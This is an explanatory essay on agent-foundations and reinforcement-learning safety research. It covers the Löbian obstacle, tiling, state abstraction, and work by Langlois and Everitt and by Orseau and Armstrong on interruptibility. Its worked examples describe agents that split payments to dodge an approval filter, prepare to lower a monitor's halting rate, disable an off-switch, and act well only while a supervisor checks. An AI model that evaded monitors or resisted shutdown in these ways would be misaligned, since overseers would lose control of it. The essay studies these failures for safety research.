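In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that the most natural basis for an agent's general statements about its successor fails. They called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

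Take an agent that leaves its fallback action only when it can prove, in a formal system *T*, that another action is at least as good. It is considering whether to build a successor that works in the same way and also uses *T*. It would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will leave its own fallback only for an action that it has proved, in *T*, to be at least as good.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
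3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as its fallback.
4. The successor's fallback is at least as good as mine, so building the successor is at least as good as my fallback.

A person who trusts *T* would accept this argument, but the agent has to carry it out inside *T*, where it gets stuck at step 2. Step 2, applied to the sentence "0 = 1", implies that *T* never proves 0 = 1, so *T* is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

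Löb's theorem also rules out adding step 2 to *T* as an axiom, even if only for sentences about which actions are good. Let φ(*b*) be the sentence "Action *b* is at least as good as the successor's fallback." If *T* proves "If φ(*b*) is provable in *T*, then φ(*b*)" for every action *b*, then *T* proves φ(*b*) for every action *b*. The agent would then conclude that no action is worse than the fallback. If the fallback were to do nothing, the agent would conclude that deleting all the company's accounts is at least as good as doing nothing.

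So an agent that relies on proofs can't approve even an obviously harmless successor. By the same argument, it can't approve leaving its own program unchanged, because Fallenstein and Soares treat keeping the old program as another way of choosing what will run next.

Too much trust causes a different failure, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants to press a button at some point and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its later self will either press it or have a good argument that a still later self will do so. The agent concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. At each later step it faces the same situation and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button. This reasoning requires enough trust in one's later self, but no formal proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed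 a system around probabilities, partly to escape the Löbian obstacle, but it has almost the same flaw.

An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory can't prove that its later self will press the button, so it presses the button now and avoids the paradox. Fallenstein and Soares note that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a slightly weaker proof system. Let *T*₀ be standard set theory, let *T*₁ add the axiom that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same axiom for *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₇ can trust a successor that uses *T*₆. After seven rewrites, the agent is using *T*₀ and cannot justify another rewrite.

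Fallenstein and Soares describe a better, endless sequence in which each system trusts the next. The trust covers only statements of the form "For every *t*, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each case. An example is "For every time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*."

This restriction affects which plans an agent can hand over to its successors. "The payment will have gone through by Friday" has the required form, because a program can check it on Friday. "My successor will get the payment past the approval filter eventually" doesn't, because no amount of checking up to a given time can refute it. The restriction permits plans with deadlines but blocks open-ended reliance on later selves, which caused the procrastination paradox.

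One of the other proposals in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, Marcello's Waterfall, lets an agent trust itself but leads to endless procrastination. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a modified version and a separate proposal called parametric polymorphism avoid this.

Another approach is to weaken the logic. The proof of Löb's theorem depends on three assumptions about belief: that an agent believes what follows from its beliefs by a simple inference, that it believes it has the beliefs it has, and that it believes everything its logic can prove. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on logics that make these assumptions, and that adding ordinary assumptions about knowledge makes these logics inconsistent for agents that reflect on themselves. It proposes two weaker logics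 that avoid the problem.

### Tiling without proofs

A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so that they repeat from one version of the agent to the next like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies tiling in agents that maximise expected utility, where Löb's theorem does not obstruct it in the same way. One aim of the work is to establish when a highly capable AI would have no motive to remove its safeguards, whether by changing itself or by manipulating people.

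Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. The most interesting of their theorems states that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself:

$$E[u \mid \text{a self-modifying action}] \;\le\; \max_{a}\, E[u \mid a]$$

where *a* on the right ranges over actions that don't involve self-modification. The idea of the proof is that forcing one's later self to take a certain action is worth no more than having a later self that takes that action by choice. Since the later self will choose the best action anyway, forcing it gains nothing. The agent doesn't need to know which action that will be. It only needs to know the rule by which it will choose.

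Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes a lot. Each self-modification may change only one response and can't lead to further self-modification. The agent must also know, or overestimate, how valuable its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call the assumption almost a violation of the principle they set out to respect.

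*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an anonymous draft from 2026, tries to weaken this assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, self-modification looks better than the alternatives by at most ε. The draft argues that, for an agent that keeps learning under suitable conditions, the average error shrinks to zero. Nobody appears to have reviewed the proof. Even if it is correct, an average over many rounds allows large errors in some of them, and one such error may be enough for an agent to remove a safeguard permanently.

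The theorem is also narrower than its motivation suggests. It concerns changes to how the agent chooses, so it could help preserve a safeguard built into that process, such as a settled reluctance to deceive the clerk. But the £10,000 approval rule is outside the invoice program. Splitting a payment to avoid the rule involves no self-modification, so the theorem permits it. Tiling would even preserve the habit of splitting payments in later versions of the program. Demski himself had written in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers could solve this whole area without learning much about when humans can trust an AI.

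Other recent work gives up exact guarantees. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification of a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a gate that accepts or rejects proposed changes to an agent. It proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and reject every other change. The proof uses a change whose behaviour depends on the gate's verdict, much like the program in the diagonal proof. If testing has a fixed limit and the list of proposals is known and finite, a gate can test them all and be reliable within the limits of those tests.

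### Leaving a safeguard to a later self

Suppose the invoice program has to decide today whether to promise to pay a supplier £12,000 on the last day of the month. The company will replace its approval software before then, and the program hasn't seen the new version, so it can't predict how it will handle the approval step. It can still make the promise because it nearly always finds a way to pay on time. Its plan then contains a step such as "get the payment approved or otherwise through", and it will fill in the details later.

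To plan like this, the program only needs to represent the approval step and have some idea of its own competence. The plan doesn't determine whether the program will respect the safeguard. It might ask the clerk a week early, or it might split the invoice after finding that the new software also lets small payments through without approval.

The difficulty of verifying such a plan counts on the other side. If the program acted only on proofs, it would have to prove that whatever its later self does, the payment will go through by the deadline. The Löbian obstacle stands in its way, and so does its ignorance of the new software. But as Fallenstein and Soares themselves grant, real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. An agent that weighs probabilities can go ahead without certainty. If success gains it *g* and failure costs it *l*, compared with not trying,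 the plan is worthwhile when the probability of success *p* satisfies

$$p > \frac{l}{g + l}$$

Doubts about its later self lower *p*, so how much they restrain the agent depends on *l*. If a failed attempt only means that the payment waits for the clerk, a small chance of success is enough. If the company would shut the program down after one failed attempt, the program needs much more confidence, which it may have no way to get. Postponing the choice also reduces the risk, because the later self can examine the new software and drop the idea if it looks dangerous. Uncertainty therefore deters the agent most from plans that require an irreversible step before it knows how the rest will go.

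An agent may also be overconfident. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that edit both their own policy and the tests that check it. These agents can score better on their tests without improving the policy they actually use, for example because the tests share the policy's mistaken assumptions. Asking such an agent to check itself more carefully may not help. An agent that judged its future skill at handling safeguards by its own tests could attempt plans that fail, so the difficulty of verification would make it less successful without making it more cautious.

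On balance, abstract self-knowledge helps an agent make these plans more than the difficulty of verifying them hinders it. An agent can start with a rough estimate and improve it as it goes. The main exception is an agent that trusts its later selves so completely that it keeps putting the matter off, like the one with the button. That agent would never change the approval rule, but it would also put off tasks such as paying invoices.

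Deferred plans are also harder for overseers to check. If the clerk reads the program's plan today, she will find no mention of split payments, because the program hasn't considered them yet. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, raises a similar difficulty for systems that change how they improve themselves. A new version may alter its safeguards or relax its standards for accepting further changes, so guarantees about the old version need rechecking each time. The survey lists as an open question whether such guarantees can last through many successive updates.

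## Which details a coarse model keeps: a worked example with a monitor

The size limit does not determine which details of a safeguard a coarse model keeps. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards which actions work best, have studied which details a model can leave out without making the agent's decisions much worse.

### Merging states

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward *t* steps away counts γ^*t* times as much as the same reward now. The value of an action in a state, written *Q*, is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then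 acts as well as possible.

State abstraction sorts states into groups, and the agent plans with the groups. One strict rule for sorting them is bisimulation, which the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) also calls model-irrelevance abstraction. Two states may share a group only if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group. The invoice program can merge two states that differ only in the colour of the clerk's coat, but not two that differ in whether she is at her desk or on holiday, because a payment of £12,000 goes through quickly when she is at her desk and waits when she is on holiday.

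A looser rule merges two states if every action has the same value in both. Suppose a payment is stuck, either with the clerk or at the bank. If each action, including waiting, is worth the same in both cases, the program can treat the cases as one. But if splitting the payment would get it past the clerk and not past the bank, the value of splitting differs, and the states stay separate. This rule therefore distinguishes a safeguard from an ordinary fault when the difference affects what the agent can gain.

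In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman set out five types of exact merging, including these two, and showed that merging states with equal action values loses no reward. Exact matches are rare, however, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow states to share a group if each action's values differ by at most a small amount ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss from any starting state *s* is at most

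$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\text{merged}}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here *V*\* is the best total reward the agent could expect, and *V*^merged is what it can expect if it plans with the groups and then acts in the real world. The possible loss is proportional to ε and grows quickly as the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.9, the total reward can't exceed 10, and a tolerance of 0.01 limits the loss to 2. With γ = 0.99, the total reward can't exceed 100, but the same tolerance limits the loss only to 200, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee anything, ε has to be below 0.05 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

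Abel and colleagues also bound the loss from merging states with similar rewards and transitions. That bound is much weaker because it grows with the number of states. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.00006.

These bounds also limit when an accurate model can merge states that differ in their safeguards. If sending a large payment is worth 0.8 when the approval filter is off and 0.3 when it is on, any tolerance below 0.5 keeps the two states separate. When a model does merge states, it gives the group a weighted average of their rewards and transition probabilities. For example, if the filter works nine days in ten and the program merges the days when it works with the days when it doesn't, its model may contain a filter that holds nine large payments in ten.

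A grouping that suits one task may not suit another. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a workshop paper that builds on the 2006 framework, studies how an agent can reuse groupings across tasks instead of starting again each time. If the invoice program learned its groupings at a company where nobody checked payments, those groupings might merge states that the program needs to separate at a company where a clerk checks payments.

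### Judging a model by its values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judge a model by the results it gives in planning. A planning agent repeatedly calculates the reward it will get now plus the discounted value of the state it will reach next:

$$T_{\pi}v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right]$$

In this formula, *A* is the action that the policy π picks in state *s*, *S′* is the next state, and *v* is a function that gives each state a value. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if the formula gives the same results in both models for all of those policies and functions.

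Suppose 30% of large payments wait for the clerk and 70% wait for her manager. If every value function in the set gives both kinds of waiting the same value, a model in which all large payments wait for the clerk is value equivalent to the real world. The model is wrong about who approves payments, but this error never affects a plan. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains that such models can disregard parts of the environment that are irrelevant to the task.

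Fewer models qualify as the sets of policies and value functions grow, and only the true model qualifies once they contain every policy and every value function. Grimm and colleagues calculate how fast the range of qualifying models shrinks when the rewards are known. In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, specifying all the transition probabilities takes 360 numbers. Four independent policies and five independent value functions leave at most 200 of these undetermined. Increasing the number of independent value functions to ten leaves none undetermined.

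Both sets have to grow, though. If no policy in the set ever takes a certain action, the model can be wrong about that action's effects, no matter how many value functions there are. An agent that never considers interfering with a monitor can therefore plan well with a model that is completely wrong about what interference would do.

How the agent learns its model also matters. Grimm and colleagues prove that fitting a limited model to make the observed transitions as probable as possible can miss a value-equivalent model, even when one is available. A model fitted to predict everything might use its capacity on daily emails and lose detail about a rare halt that greatly reduces reward. Fitting the model to estimate value instead would make it more likely to keep the halt.

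Arumugam (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treats choosing what to model as data compression. The method can search for the simplest model that loses no more than a chosen amount of reward, or for the best model that fits within a given capacity. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) adds that measuring errors by their effect on values directs limited capacity to the parts of the model that planning needs. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) similarly argues that a useful world-model must capture how the environment responds to actions and which hidden variables matter for control, but need not reproduce every detail of the world.

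### Three routes and a monitor

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. An agent can finish a job in three ways:

- Route A pays 6, and the monitor never halts it.
- Route B pays 10, but the monitor halts it with probability 0.9, and then it pays 0.
- Route C costs 2 for preparation that lowers the probability of a halt to 0.1. The agent then takes route B.

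On average, route A earns 6, route B earns 0.1 × 10 = 1, and route C earns 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. What the agent chooses depends on what its model contains:

| What the model contains | Expected from A | Expected from B | Expected from C | Choice | Real average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 6 | 10 | 8 | B | 1 |
| A monitor that halts B with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does | 6 | 1 | −1 | A | 6 |
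| A monitor that halts B with probability 0.9, or 0.1 after preparation | 6 | 1 | 7 | C | 7 |

An agent whose model leaves out the monitor behaves no more safely, because it takes the route that the monitor exists to stop. The monitor halts it nine times in ten. Adding the figure of 0.9 to the agent's model deters it from route B, while adding 0.1 lets it plan around the monitor. Neither figure describes the monitor's code or who runs it, or requires the agent to predict its own reasoning.

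The figures can also be very rough. Route A is better than route B whenever the probability of a halt is above 0.4, and route C is better than route A whenever preparation lowers that probability below 0.2. The agent would make the same choices if its model contained only the facts that route B usually fails without preparation and almost always works with it.

Knowing the 0.9 raises the agent's average earnings by 5, from 1 to 6. Knowing the 0.1 as well raises them by another 1, to 7. Suppose that learning and storing each figure reduces these earnings by *c*. The agent then does best with both figures if *c* is below 1, with only the 0.9 if *c* is between 1 and 5, and with neither if *c* is above 5. In the middle case, it knows that the monitor will probably stop it but not how to avoid this.

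This middle case is the closest the example comes to a hidden safeguard. But the agent's model includes the monitor and not a way around it, and the monitor deters the agent only because the model includes it.

Cohen and colleagues use a memory penalty of this kind for their agent in a sealed room. The penalty has to exclude every accurate world-model that isn't benign. Roughly, a world-model is benign if it does not represent an episode's rewards as resulting from events outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode caused.

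"Accurate" here refers only to predictions about what the agent actually does. In the three-route example, the model with a fixed halting probability is accurate in this sense as long as the agent keeps to route A, because its mistake about route C never shows up in those predictions.

### How stable the middle case is

Suppose *c* is 2, so the agent keeps the 0.9 and drops the 0.1. If every payoff triples, including the cost of preparation, the 0.9 is worth 15 and the 0.1 is worth 3. Both values now exceed *c*, so the agent does best to learn both and take route C.

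Repetition has the same effect. If the agent learns a figure once and uses it for three similar jobs, the 0.1 is again worth 3. More capacity also removes the middle case if it lowers *c* below 1. A large system needs almost no extra capacity to store another probability, so most of *c* probably comes from finding out what the probability is.

If only route B's payoff increases, the order can reverse. When route B pays 20, it earns 2 on average and route C earns 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16, so the 0.9 is worth 4 and the 0.1 is worth another 10.

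The middle case lasts longest when the agent has no reason to experiment. Its model gives route C an average loss of 1, so an agent that trusts the model never chooses that route. It may still take route C by accident or to explore. Suppose the agent starts with odds of 100 to 1 against the idea that preparation lowers the probability of a halt to 0.1. A successful run is nine times as likely if the idea is true, so three successes in a row multiply the odds in its favour by 729, to about 7 to 1. The agent now expects about 6.04 from route C, slightly more than the 6 it gets from route A.

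Overseers can protect the monitor more reliably by making route C a bad choice even for an agent that knows everything about it. With the original payoffs, route C is a bad choice if preparation reduces the agent's payoff by more than 3, or if it can't lower the probability of a halt below 0.2. The agent then chooses route A no matter how much capacity it has.

However, this protection has to grow as the stakes rise. If route B is worth 20, the protection holds only if preparation uses up more than 12 of that value or leaves the probability of a halt above 0.6. The middle case is therefore unreliable, because an agent can leave it just by doing more valuable work or gaining experience.

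### What capable agents must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study what an agent must know if it performs well when its environment changes. The agent observes part of its environment and makes a single decision. Somebody then changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent about the change. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

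Suppose the agent chooses well after every such change to any variable and every random mixture of changes. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of this type, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences its reward. If the agent is optimal, the model is exact. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links.

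The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect its reward by changing the environment. It therefore covers a filter that is on some days and off on others, regardless of what the agent does. It does not cover the monitor in the three-route example, which reacts to the agent's choice and then changes the agent's reward. Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax this assumption.

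In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents that act over many steps and do change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from any other, and its transition probabilities are fixed. The agent can see which state it is in. Its goals are sequences such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between two such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

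The proof infers the agent's probabilities from its choices. Suppose we want to know how often the agent expects the monitor to halt route B. We give it the goal of making ten attempts, and it must commit at the start to one of two results, either at most *k* halts or more than *k*. If the real probability of a halt is 0.9, there is a 74% chance of more than 8 halts and a 65% chance of at most 9. A good agent therefore chooses "more than 8" when *k* is 8 and "at most 9" when *k* is 9. From this switch, we can infer that the probability is about 0.9.

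Richens and colleagues prove that the error in a probability *P* recovered in this way is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the halting probability is 0.9 and an agent achieves goals of depth 101 at least 90% as often as possible, we can estimate that probability from the agent's behaviour to within about 0.045. Longer goals and better performance make the estimate more precise.

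The model can still miss rare events. If the real probability is 0.001, the same formula allows an error of about 0.005, several times the probability. The agent might therefore have learned nothing about an off-switch that someone presses once in a thousand steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate results does not need to learn any of these probabilities.

They tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about performance. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

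Two of the theorem's assumptions fit safeguards badly. The theorem assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it covers an off-switch only if somebody can turn the agent back on. It also assumes that transition probabilities stay fixed, but they change when overseers update their safeguards. Finally, the theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

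*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. If the agent's goals refer to the real state of the world, a nearly optimal agent must know the probabilities even when it can't see the state. But if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations. A hidden monitor that never changes those observations could therefore be missing from its model.

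*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to perform well only on average over a set of goals. The proof again treats each goal as a bet between two outcomes. Suppose the better bet succeeds 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. An agent that picks the worse bet 30% of the time succeeds 60% of the time, a fifth less often than it could. An agent that performs well therefore can't often choose wrongly when one bet is clearly better. But when the two bets are almost equally likely to succeed, choosing the worse one barely lowers the agent's success rate, so good performance shows little about what the agent knows.

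Nayebi also proves that these tests can reveal what follows from each action but not, in general, what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. An agent needs only the first kind of knowledge to plan around a safeguard.

None of these theorems shows that an agent knows about a safeguard that never affected the goals it is good at. Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. One goal in the ten-attempt example was to run into the monitor more than eight times, but nobody would train an invoice program to do that. Training the program to pay suppliers by Friday tests its knowledge of the approval filter only if the filter affects whether payments arrive by then.

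Performance on a single goal reveals even less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for one goal contains *n* log *m* bits of information about a world with *n* states and *m* actions. For 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 2,000 bits, whereas a full table of transition probabilities has four million entries.

Most useful agents are between these extremes. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) argues that an agent that can achieve results useful in many tasks must have a predictive model of part of the world. Getting a payment through is such a result for the invoice program, so its partial model would probably include the approval limit. As an agent becomes good at more goals, it also becomes more likely that at least one of them involves any given safeguard.

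### When a useful model leaves a safeguard out

A model learned for its usefulness can omit a safeguard if including it would not have helped the agent get more reward. The most obvious case is a safeguard that never acted while the agent was learning. If nobody has ever pressed the off-switch, a model without it fits the agent's experience just as well and is simpler. Unless the agent learns about the switch from another source, such as a manual, it can't plan around the switch before someone first uses it. After that, the agent stays ignorant of the switch only if it has stopped learning or uses a learning rule that ignores interventions.

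An active safeguard can also make too little difference to be worth including in the agent's model. If the monitor in the three-route example halted route B only 30% of the time, route B would earn 7 on average, and the agent would choose it whether or not its model included the monitor. Preparation would not help, because route C would also earn 7.

Whether a difference is small can depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a monitor only keeps a log, and an auditor who reads it fifty steps later imposes a penalty of 10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the penalty counts for about 0.05 at the time of the action, so the agent loses almost nothing by ignoring it. With γ = 0.99, it counts for about 6. A short-sighted agent's model could therefore leave out a safeguard that a far-sighted agent's model includes.

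Finally, a safeguard's effects can look like noise. Richens and Everitt describe a variable that changes how widely the agent's reward varies but not its average. An agent that maximises average reward makes the same choice whatever the variable's value, so its behaviour can't show that it knows about the variable. A check that delays some payments and speeds up others could have this effect. Richens and Everitt point out that the effects must cancel exactly, which happens only for very specific values. If the check slowed payments slightly on average, an optimal agent that could adapt to every change would have to know about it, although a suboptimal one might still miss it.

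An agent can still learn from halts that look random if they lower the average reward, as those on route B do. Even if it blames a bad network connection, it can learn that route B fails nine times in ten, and it will avoid the route for that reason. Overseers can also make checks random on purpose, which hides when they happen but not how often. If the agent notices that the supposed network faults nearly always stop after a certain preparation, it has learned how to get around the monitor without knowing that there is one.

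## Agents that ignore interventions, and why they do

Some learning algorithms ignore their safeguards completely. An overseer can override them thousands of times, greatly reducing their reward, and they still choose the actions she blocks. They are nearly as ignorant of their safeguards as the argument about hidden safeguards implies, but for a different reason.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

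Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study these algorithms with an extended version of the Markov decision process. A modified-action Markov decision process has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor, plus an action selection function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

This is the probability that action *a* happens in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. In an ordinary Markov decision process, it equals π(*a* | *s*), the probability that the policy itself picks *a*. An overseer, a filter or a broken motor can make the two probabilities differ.

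For example, a filter that blocks some actions and leaves the others in proportion has the function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *Z* is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. Suppose the invoice program's policy is to send a payment with probability 0.6, hold it with probability 0.3 and ask the clerk with probability 0.1. If the filter blocks sending, the program holds the payment with probability 0.75 and asks the clerk with probability 0.25.

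The function can depend on the agent's whole policy, not only on what the policy does in the current state, so it can also describe an overseer who tests the agent in simulation before letting it act.

An agent can get around such modifications in two ways. It can change its surroundings so that the modifications happen less often, as the invoice program would if it uninstalled the filter. Or it can change its own behaviour to avoid triggering them, as the program does when it splits a payment. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter by finding inputs that the filter misjudged.

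### How the learning rule decides

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the value of each action in each state. After the agent carries out action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and reaches state *s′*, the algorithm moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) a little way towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The maximum assumes that the agent will take the best action next and that nobody will change it. Another standard algorithm, Sarsa, uses the next action itself instead of the best one:

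$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

When an overseer can change actions, the choice of *a′* becomes ambiguous, so Langlois and Everitt study two versions of Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that is actually taken next. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not the overseer would change it.

Suppose the invoice program first prepares a large payment and then sends it. Sending is worth 10 and holding is worth nothing, but a filter turns "send" into "hold" nine times in ten. All these algorithms learn from the action that was executed, so they count each blocked payment as holding. Only the payments that went through affect the estimated value of sending, which stays at 10. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa value preparing the payment at 0.9 × 10 = 9. Empirical Sarsa values it at 0.9 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0) = 0.9.

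Empirical Sarsa accounts for interventions in later steps but not in the current one. If the program could do another job worth 5 instead, Empirical Sarsa would choose that job, while the other two would keep preparing payments that the filter blocks. But if a payment is already prepared, Empirical Sarsa tries to send it, because it also assigns sending a value of 10.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values that would be correct without modifications. The proofs require every action to happen infinitely often in every state, which a strict filter can prevent. Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but sometimes they have none.

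Evolution strategies, by contrast, try many variants of a policy, measure the total reward of each, and move towards the variants with the highest totals. They don't use the structure of the decision process, so a policy that avoids an intervention earns more reward and training favours it.

Whether Q-learning ignores modifications to its actions also depends on which action its designers record. If the invoice program recorded the action it chose instead of the action carried out, each blocked payment would count as a failed attempt to send. The value of sending would fall to 1, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the filter. Designers have this choice only when the modification depends solely on the policy's action probabilities in the current state.

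### The experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in an environment called Simulation-Oversight. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. It can then complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent is in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, with a penalty of 3.

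Each algorithm arrived at the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The averages in the last column follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | First choice | Action in simulation | Attempted action in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
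| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and worked properly everywhere would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy earned more by working properly in simulation, where the supervisor was checking, and exploiting the flaw in reality. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did worst because the supervisor caught them every time. Langlois and Everitt argue that these two may still be the best agents to have, because the supervisor can see from their behaviour that the reward function is flawed.

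They also used two gridworlds, small maps on which an agent moves one square at a time, from a 2017 collection called *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In Off-Switch, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables its off-switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but this makes many of its later moves random. Each algorithm had 15 training runs.

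Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off-switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off-switch and avoided the whisky. No algorithm did well on both maps, because the supervisor and the whisky both change the agent's actions, and each algorithm either accounts for such changes or ignores them. Late in training, though, Virtual Sarsa became more likely to disable the switch, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable training.

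### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to keep an agent from learning to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats the shutdowns as part of its task, a trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay indoors.

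Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, and not as an event in its environment. After a history *h*, the agent acts according to

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta\, I(h)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1 - \theta\, I(h)\bigr)\, \pi(a \mid h)$$

Here *I*(*h*) indicates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly the situation calls for an interruption, and π^INT is what the agent does when someone interrupts it, such as standing still. The number θ limits how often interruptions take effect. It gradually approaches 1 but stays below 1 while the agent is learning, so that it can still explore.

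An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong give a simple case in which an agent that takes account of interruptions is not safely interruptible. One option gives a reward of 1 at every step but exposes the agent to interruptions, and the other gives 0.9 without exposing it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the options are worth 2 and 1.8 in total if there are no interruptions. If θ is at least one half, interruptions reduce the value of the first option to at most 1.75, so the agent switches to the second.

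"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible if it explores enough, and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it draws the next action from its own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. Deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data would not work as well. In the Future of Humanity Institute's account of the paper, Armstrong warns that this changes an agent's behaviour in unfortunate ways. For example, a warehouse robot that is interrupted whenever it goes out in the rain would have no record of ever doing so.

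Orseau and Armstrong's proof relies on off-policy learning. An off-policy algorithm can learn the value of one policy while following another, so Q-learning can learn the value of the best policy even when interruptions keep it from following that policy. An on-policy algorithm such as Sarsa learns the value of the policy it follows, interruptions included. But Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction doesn't predict which algorithms ignore interventions, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ignores them too. An algorithm ignores interventions if it values the next step by the action the agent would have taken rather than the action the overseer allows.

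Limits on self-prediction don't cause this behavior. Virtual Sarsa has full access to its own policy and consults it at every update, yet it never learns about the filter. The evolution strategy deceives the supervisor even though it has no model of itself or of the supervisor. That result also weakens the last step of the argument about hidden safeguards. An agent may be unable to plan around something its model leaves out, but the evolution strategy's training found a policy that got past the supervisor without any planning.

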